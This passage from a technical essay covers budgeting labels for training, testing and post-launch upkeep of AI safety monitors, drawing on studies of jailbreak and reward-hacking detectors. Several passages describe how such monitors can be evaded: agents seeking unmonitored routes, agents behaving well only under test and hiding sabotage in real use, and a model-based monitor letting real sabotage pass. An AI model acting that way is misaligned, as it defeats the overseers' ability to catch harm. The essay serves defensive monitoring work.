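The losses fell only slightly, but even small reductions were expensive because the curves were so shallow at those points. On the combined clothing and digits data, buying the same number of examples for each slice took 15% to 100% more budget to reach the same loss as Slice Tuner. Slice Tuner also beat equal purchases when each slice started with only 30 examples and the curves were very noisy.

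When Tae and Whang fitted the curves once and spent the whole budget on clothing and digits, the largest gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss grew from 0.69 to 1.17. Refitting the curves between batches reduced the gap to 0.40–0.49.

The experiments didn't include monitors, and they relied on 500 validation examples per slice that didn't count towards the budget. At the earlier price of $172 per agent transcript, those examples would cost $86,000 per domain, far more than many developers could save by dividing the budget better. A much smaller validation set would make the curves less reliable. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) partly addresses this problem with a method for planning purchases from sources with different prices that accounts for uncertainty in the fitted curve.

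### When the guesses are wrong

The average rule tolerates fairly large errors in the weights. The table shows what happens in the $30,000 example, without transfer, if the developer guesses a weight of 10% for the expert domain but the true weight is different.

| True weight of the expert domain | Average error, best split | Average error, split chosen for 10% | Average error, 194 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
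| 1% | 0.016*b* | 0.018*b* | 0.072*b* |
| 10% | 0.026*b* | 0.026*b* | 0.072*b* |
| 20% | 0.034*b* | 0.035*b* | 0.072*b* |
| 50% | 0.054*b* | 0.063*b* | 0.072*b* |

The average error is only 3% above the minimum if the true weight is twice the guess, and 18% above it if the true weight is five times the guess. The worst-case split has a lower average error than the split chosen for a 10% weight only if the true weight is above 59%.

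For mixed sources, Harding and colleagues prove a similar limit. If every share is within a small relative error *ε* of its true value, the result is worse by a factor of at most about 1 + 6*ε*, or 30% worse for errors of 5%. The usual loss may be much smaller.

Mistakes in the curves affect the worst-case rule much more than the average rule. Suppose the developer estimates that *b* is twice as large in the expert domain as in the ordinary one, when it is the same in both. Under the average rule, the developer buys 107 expert labels instead of 84, and the average error rises by 2%. Under the worst-case rule, the developer buys 198 expert labels but only 50 ordinary ones. The error in the ordinary domain is then 0.142*b*, about twice the worst error under the correct split.

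The difference arises because the average rule raises *b* to the power 1/(1+*β*), which is always below 1, while the worst-case rule raises it to the power 1/*β*. Under the worst-case rule, doubling *b* for one domain quadruples its labels relative to the others if *β* is 1/2, and multiplies them by 1,024 if *β* is 0.1. Values of *β* this small are realistic, since Rolf and colleagues estimated exponents from 0.02 to 0.54 for how a group's error fell as its own data grew.

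They also tested a worst-case rule on predicting book ratings from reviews. They fitted curves to a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used the curves to divide a new purchase. On average, the fitted split had a lower worst-genre error than an equal split or one that matched the population, without raising the overall error. But the split changed when they repeated the pilot with different random samples. Over ten trials, the share going to one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a purchase of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000. A small pilot is therefore too unreliable for planning a purchase eight times its size in one step.

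### Choosing between the average and the worst case

The average is the better aim when mistakes in different domains do similar amounts of damage and the developer has a rough idea of the traffic. A monitor for spam and mild abuse is an example, because a catch in one domain can make up for a miss in another. If mistakes do more damage in some domains than in others, the developer can weight each domain by damage as well as traffic. A domain with 10% of cases, where a mistake does ten times as much damage as elsewhere, should have a weight of 53%.

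The argument for the worst-case rule is strongest when somebody can choose where the monitor will fail. Attackers who learn that a monitor is weak on chemistry questions will ask more of them, so the deployment mix depends on the monitor, and past traffic predicts it poorly. The same applies to an agent that looks for unmonitored ways to reach a goal. Thousands of correct verdicts elsewhere also can't offset a single catastrophic failure, and the harm from that failure may be too uncertain to express as a weight.

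However, the worst-case rule can waste money on a domain that labels can't improve. Suppose that in the $30,000 example, 0.05*b* of the error in the expert domain comes from cases that nobody can judge. With 194 labels of each type, the expert domain's error would be 0.122*b*. To equalise the errors, the developer would have to give up about 125 ordinary labels to pay for 4 more expert ones, which would lower the worst error by less than 0.001*b* and raise the average error from 0.077*b* to 0.121*b*. A developer who uses this rule should stop buying labels in a domain when new batches no longer reduce its error, and try a different monitor or restrict what the system may do there.

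The rule also treats a given error rate as equally bad everywhere, so the domain it ranks worst may be one where mistakes hardly matter. Multiplying each domain's error rate by how serious a mistake is there, before comparing domains, corrects this.

Setting a minimum number of labels per domain often gives most of the benefit of the worst-case rule. The table shows three minimums for the expert domain in the original example, with the rest of the $30,000 spent on ordinary labels.

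| Minimum expert labels | Ordinary labels | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.026*b* | 0.100*b* |
| 150 | 1,500 | 0.031*b* | 0.082*b* |
| 180 | 600 | 0.044*b* | 0.075*b* |

Raising the number of expert labels from 84 to 100 reduces the worst error by 9% and increases the average error by only 1%. Going from 180 to 194 reduces the worst error by 0.003*b* but increases the average from 0.044*b* to 0.072*b*. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, the average error also changed little over a wide range of splits, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. A developer can therefore usually protect a dangerous domain without increasing the average error much, as long as they don't fully equalize errors across domains.

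The developer can buy some labels before settling the question. In the $30,000 example, both rules lead to buying at least 84 expert labels and 194 ordinary ones, which together cost about $13,600. The developer can buy these first, use them to measure transfer and update the estimates, and then decide how to spend the other $16,400.

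## Labels held back for testing and for use after launch

The budget *B* in these calculations covers only training labels. The developer also needs labels to test the monitor, and money to label cases that turn up after launch. The test labels have to stay out of training from the start, because results on cases the monitor has learned from don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

### Leaving out whole domains

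The usual test set is a random part of the labelled data, so it comes from the same sources as the training set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a monitor's score. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some harmless and some containing attacks such as jailbreaks or instructions hidden in documents. The ordinary test used new prompts from the same datasets. The stricter test, called leave-one-domain-out, treated each dataset as a domain. Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset.

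On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.997 on the ordinary test sets and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

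The probe had probably learned to recognise the sources. A separate classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source often revealed the label. But datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 percentage points. Results also depended on the monitored model. When both were trained on the other datasets, a probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in one agent dataset and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

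Rotating the left-out domain uses labels efficiently, because each label is used for training in most runs and for testing in one. The final monitor can then train on all of them. Rotation requires one training run per domain, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could be impractical for a fine-tuned language model.

The rotation stops being a clean test once the developer acts on its results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the researchers dropped several datasets from a deception probe's training mix because they generalized very poorly to the others. That is a sensible use of the method, but the average score of the remaining datasets will be too high because the poor scores were removed. The developer therefore needs a few more domains that it doesn't use for any decision until the monitor is finished.

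A left-out domain also has to differ from the training domains in a way that matters. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, science or history and tested it on the other two subjects. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations, but the lies followed the same template in every subject. The paper notes that training on one format of deception and testing on another would be stricter. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a detector trained on flattery had an AUROC of about 0.76 on padded answers, and one trained on padded answers had a similar score on flattery. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code reached only 0.55 to 0.62. A developer who left out padded answers but kept flattery would overestimate how well the detector handles cheating on code. Closely related domains should be left out together,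 as when Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password game.

### From level 1 to level 2 to level 3

Some cases, such as sabotage hidden well enough to fool every expert, can't go into a test set because nobody can label them reliably. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes an indirect test. If people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result gives some evidence about how a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would do on level 3.

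For a monitor, level 1 could be an agent that openly deletes a log, and level 2 an agent that weakens a security check inside a long code change. If recall is 90% on level 1 and 85% on level 2 after training only on level 1, the training method seems to work on harder cases. If recall falls to 40% on level 2, there is little reason to trust the method at level 3. The step from 2 to 3 may be bigger than the step from 1 to 2, so it helps to have three or four levels that people can judge and to check whether recall drops more with each step. Hase and colleagues found that easy training data recovered less of the gap when the test questions were further from the training data in difficulty.

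This inference fails if the system behaves differently when tested, as Carlsmith acknowledges. An agent that recognises a test might misbehave only crudely, or not at all, and hide its actions much better in real use. A language model used as the monitor could judge test cases honestly but let real sabotage pass. More test labels don't help, because they all describe behaviour under test. Inserting known bad actions into real traffic makes it harder for a monitor to recognise the test, but doesn't show what the agent would do on its own.

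The ladder can also mislead when no system is being strategic. The labels on levels 1 and 2 record what people noticed. A monitor that had learned to predict what annotators would flag would do well on both levels but miss whatever fools annotators at level 3. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, makes the related argument that hard-to-supervise tasks in automated safety research can lead to convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even when the AI is not scheming.

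Inserted misbehaviour offers a partial check, because the developer knows the right label without asking an annotator. The developer gives these transcripts to annotators who don't know what was inserted and keeps the ones they mislabel. A monitor trained on ordinary annotators' labels that still catches many of these cases has learned more than the annotators' habits. Catching them is stronger evidence about level 3 than a good score on cases that annotators find without help.

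### Setting the threshold on separate data

A developer needs three separate sets of labels, one for training the monitor, one for choosing its alarm threshold and one for the final test. If the developer instead used the final test to choose the threshold, and put it just above the highest score among 100 harmless test cases, the test would show no false alarms however poor the monitor was. On average, about 1% of new harmless cases would still exceed that threshold.

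The harmless cases used to set the threshold should come from real use wherever possible. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. They set its threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of a curated set of instructions, but it raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. The small sample of 200 prompts used to set the threshold wasn't the main problem, because a threshold set on equally few real-user prompts did better. Thresholds also carried over better between two collections of real-user prompts than from the curated set to either one.

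Agents have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) aims to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao fixed the thresholds on 100 harmless cases before looking at the test set. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test cases, which involved different tasks. If Gao had tuned the thresholds on the test cases instead, the reported rate would have looked fine and the shift would have stayed hidden.

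The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks an agent after each of ten steps, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that reviews whole tasks should set the threshold using the highest score in each task, so that a harmless task with ten steps counts as one case.

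### How many test domains to open

A developer with a fixed testing budget can label a few cases in each of many domains or many cases in each of a few. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they interview people in a sample of towns. Traveling to each town costs money, but people in the same town tend to give similar answers, so the tenth interview there is worth less than the first.

Let *C* be the cost of opening a test domain, *c* the cost of a label, and *ρ* the similarity of results within a domain. If *ρ* is 0, the monitor's true recall is the same in every domain. If it is 1, the monitor catches everything in some domains and nothing in the others. With *K* domains, *m* bad cases in each and an average recall of *p*, the variance of the measured average is

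*p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ*/*K* + (1 − *ρ*)/(*Km*))

More labels in the same domains shrink only the second term. The total cost is *K*(*C* + *cm*), and for a fixed budget the variance is smallest when

*m* = √((*C*/*c*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

In an invented case, a developer has $13,000 for testing, opening a domain costs $2,000, a label costs $20 and *ρ* is 0.1. Then *m* is √(100 × 9), or 30. Each domain costs $2,600 including labels, so the developer can afford five. The table compares this with other ways of spending the money, assuming 80% recall.

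| Test domains | Bad cases in each | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 225 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 62 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.075 |

The developer with one domain has 550 labels instead of 150, but twice the standard error. The usual formula, which treats all 550 cases as independent, would give a standard error of 0.017. That is correct for this one domain but far too small for new domains.

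The right value of *ρ* is hard to know in advance. At 80% recall, a *ρ* of 0.1 means that true recall varies between domains with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Fomin's results suggest more variation. Recall on the six attack-only datasets ranged from 43% to 99% when each was left out, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.23. With that value, the best *m* in the example would be 18. Five domains with 30 cases each would still be reasonable, but the standard error would rise to 0.090.

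At the earlier price of $172 per agent transcript, with the other figures unchanged, the formula gives 10 transcripts per domain. If each domain also needs a $20,000 simulated website, the formula gives 34 transcripts, and a single test domain costs about $27,800. Many developers could afford only one or two such domains. They would do better to reuse existing environments for some test domains than to label hundreds of transcripts in a new one.

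The formula assumes that the test domains resemble a random draw from the domains the monitor will meet. Five domains the developer picked for convenience may all be easier than the next one. Even a random draw of five gives only a rough estimate. The variation between domains is itself uncertain, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way (18 percentage points in the example) instead of 2. That is precise enough to detect a monitor whose recall collapses on new domains, but not to distinguish 80% recall from 85%. Recall in any single domain has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a worst-case comparison needs more cases in whichever domains look worst.

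All of these are bad cases. False alarms need a separate count, and there a simple rule helps. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is 1%, the chance that it raises no alarm on 300 independent harmless cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no false alarm in 300 cases can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. Gao uses the same calculation to find the fewest harmless cases from which a threshold can be set with 95% confidence:

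number of cases ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − target rate)

This gives 59 cases for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. One of Gao's settings had 23 cases, too few even for a 10% target, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao declined to report the resulting zero false alarms as a success. Similarly, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases.

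Checking 3,000 harmless cases can be inexpensive if they come from ordinary traffic in which bad cases are very rare. The developer can run the monitor on all of them and pay someone to read only the ones it flags.

That shortcut doesn't work for recall, because the misses are among the unflagged transcripts, which nobody reads. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad. Finding no bad transcripts in a sample of 300 unflagged ones shows only that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged transcripts are bad, which would be true even if the monitor caught nothing.

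### Getting more from each test label

The formula for *m* is for estimating how a monitor will do in domains nobody has listed. For a fixed list of domains, the developer may want an accurate figure for each one, and some need more labels than others. The standard rule, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is

*n*(*d*) ∝ √(*w*(*d*) × *v*(*d*) / *c*(*d*))

where *w*(*d*) is how much an accurate figure for the domain matters, *v*(*d*) is the variance of a single result there and *c*(*d*) is the price of a label. A domain with four times the variance gets twice as many labels. If two domains matter equally and have the same variance, but labels cost $5 in one and $150 in the other, the developer should buy about 5.5 of the cheaper labels for each expensive one.

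*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) combines this rule with cheap model labels. In an invented example, a model judges 10,000 alarms and calls 60% of them real. Experts check a random 200 and find that 54% are real, but the model had called 62% of those 200 real. The model was 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the alarms is 52%. The method can also give the model's labels less weight where they correlate poorly with the experts' labels. *v*(*d*) then becomes the variation left after the correction, which is small wherever the model nearly always agrees with the experts.

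Nobody knows these variances before buying labels. Ye and colleagues therefore start with three human labels per task, then send each new one to the task where they expect it to add the most precision per dollar, with an allowance for tasks whose variance is still uncertain. In simulations with 100 tasks, this matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%, because an even split was already close to ideal. A developer whose test domains have similar prices and error rates can divide the labels equally.

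Within a domain, the developer can also choose cases that are more likely to reveal mistakes. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides the cases into groups, such as by predicted class, and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, the method picks suspicious cases more often and corrects for this afterwards. If a transcript was five times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, a mistake found in it counts as one fifth of a mistake. Without this correction, the estimated error rate would be much too high, as in any sample chosen by active learning.

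The gains depended heavily on the data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured how many times larger the squared error was under random sampling with the same number of labels. Random sampling would need roughly that many times as many labels to be equally precise.

| Data | Labels | Groups only | Suspicious cases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
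| Company data, 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combination didn't always do best. With 80 labels on another set of digits, picking suspicious cases without groups scored 3.44, while the combination scored 2.20. An adaptive method, which updates its choices as labels arrive, also did better than the combination on MNIST.

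The company data is the closest to a monitor's situation because errors were rare, but none of these classifiers watched an AI system. The method helps when the classifier's scores indicate where it is wrong, which they don't when it confidently passes a bad transcript. If such a transcript has only a hundredth of the chance of being picked that it would have under random sampling, the developer will probably never see it, and if it is picked, it counts as 100 mistakes. Giving every case a minimum chance, perhaps half of what it would have under random sampling, limits the weight of any one mistake to 2.

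Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman's rule generally impractical for this job because estimating the variances would itself take many labels. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the variances as they label. The disagreement is mostly about logistics. A developer who can label in several batches can adjust the allocation after each one, but one who must order every test label at once should divide them in proportion to traffic.

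### Money for after launch

After launch, real traffic will contain kinds of cases that no pilot included, and the developer can buy labels that cover them. Only then can the developer choose labels with knowledge of the deployment distribution, so it makes sense to hold some money back even if the monitor could use more training labels now.

The most detailed recent evidence on how to use labels after launch comes from computer networks. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 21 types of household device, such as cameras and smart speakers, from their internet traffic. Over two years, its accuracy declined as the devices' behaviour changed, then partly recovered, at a pace that differed between devices. Retraining each week on all the new traffic almost eliminated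 the decline, but would have required labelling about 33,000 records a week.

Labelling only the records that a detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged gave an average F1 of 0.917 across device types. Labelling a uniform random sample instead, with its size set by the share of records flagged, raised the average to 0.965. The flagged records had covered only part of the new behaviour. One smart speaker's F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in a week and stayed low the next week, even after retraining on flagged records.

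However, this comparison isn't a fair test of how to choose records to label, because the uniform samples contained about four times as many labels (10.2% of the traffic against 2.7%). A later experiment fixed the budget at 0.1% of traffic, or about 33 records a week. Labeling uniform samples gave an F1 of 0.897, and labeling the records the classifier was least confident about gave 0.885. This small difference favors uniform sampling, but the experiment didn't test the detector's own selections.

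Azizi and colleagues found a better use for the detector, which was to decide how much to label. They set each week's number of labels to

weekly maximum × (share flagged this week / highest weekly share so far)

If the maximum is 40 labels, the highest share so far is 8%, and this week's share is 2%, the developer labels 10 randomly chosen records. Setting the amount this way used 17% fewer labels than always buying the maximum, and the F1 of 0.893 was within the normal variation between runs. Using the classifier's confidence to set the amount worked about equally well.

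Only part of this carries over to AI monitors. In the network study, nearly every record belonged to a class the classifier had to recognise, so a random sample was full of useful cases. If one agent transcript in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 33 transcripts a week would include a bad one about once every six years. Uniform samples can keep the threshold up to date and update the monitor on harmless behaviour, but bad cases have to come from alarms, user reports, incident investigations and searches for transcripts like those already found. Unlike household devices, a person or agent may also try to evade the monitor, and could change behaviour without looking unfamiliar. A rule that adds labels only when the detector reacts would then reduce labelling just when it was needed.

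The spending rule is still useful if it includes a minimum. A developer could label ten random transcripts every week, whatever the detector shows, and label more when the share of unfamiliar transcripts, the alarm rate or the share of false alarms rises. At $172 per transcript, ten a week costs about $45,000 over six months, which may be more than the whole test set costs. Developers with less money can label fewer, or have a cheap labeller read the sample first and have experts check a random subset of its verdicts.

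The reserve also has to cover surprises, such as an incident that reveals a new kind of misbehaviour. For each new kind, 40 transcripts for training and 30 for testing would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of any new environment. No study shows what share of a budget to hold back, so the developer can base the reserve on this cost and the number of new kinds the team could realistically handle before the next round of funding. A company launching a chat filter much like its last one needs a smaller reserve than one giving agents access to new tools. If several months pass without much change, the developer can spend some of the reserve on the domain with the weakest test results.

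The developer should split new cases between training and testing, and assign each batch before anyone examines the monitor's mistakes. Transcripts from the same user or incident should stay together so that near-copies don't end up in both sets. The original test domains gradually become less useful as tests, because each time the developer revises the monitor in response to their results, they become a little more like training data. The developer can then move them into the training set and hold back a domain first seen after launch to replace them.
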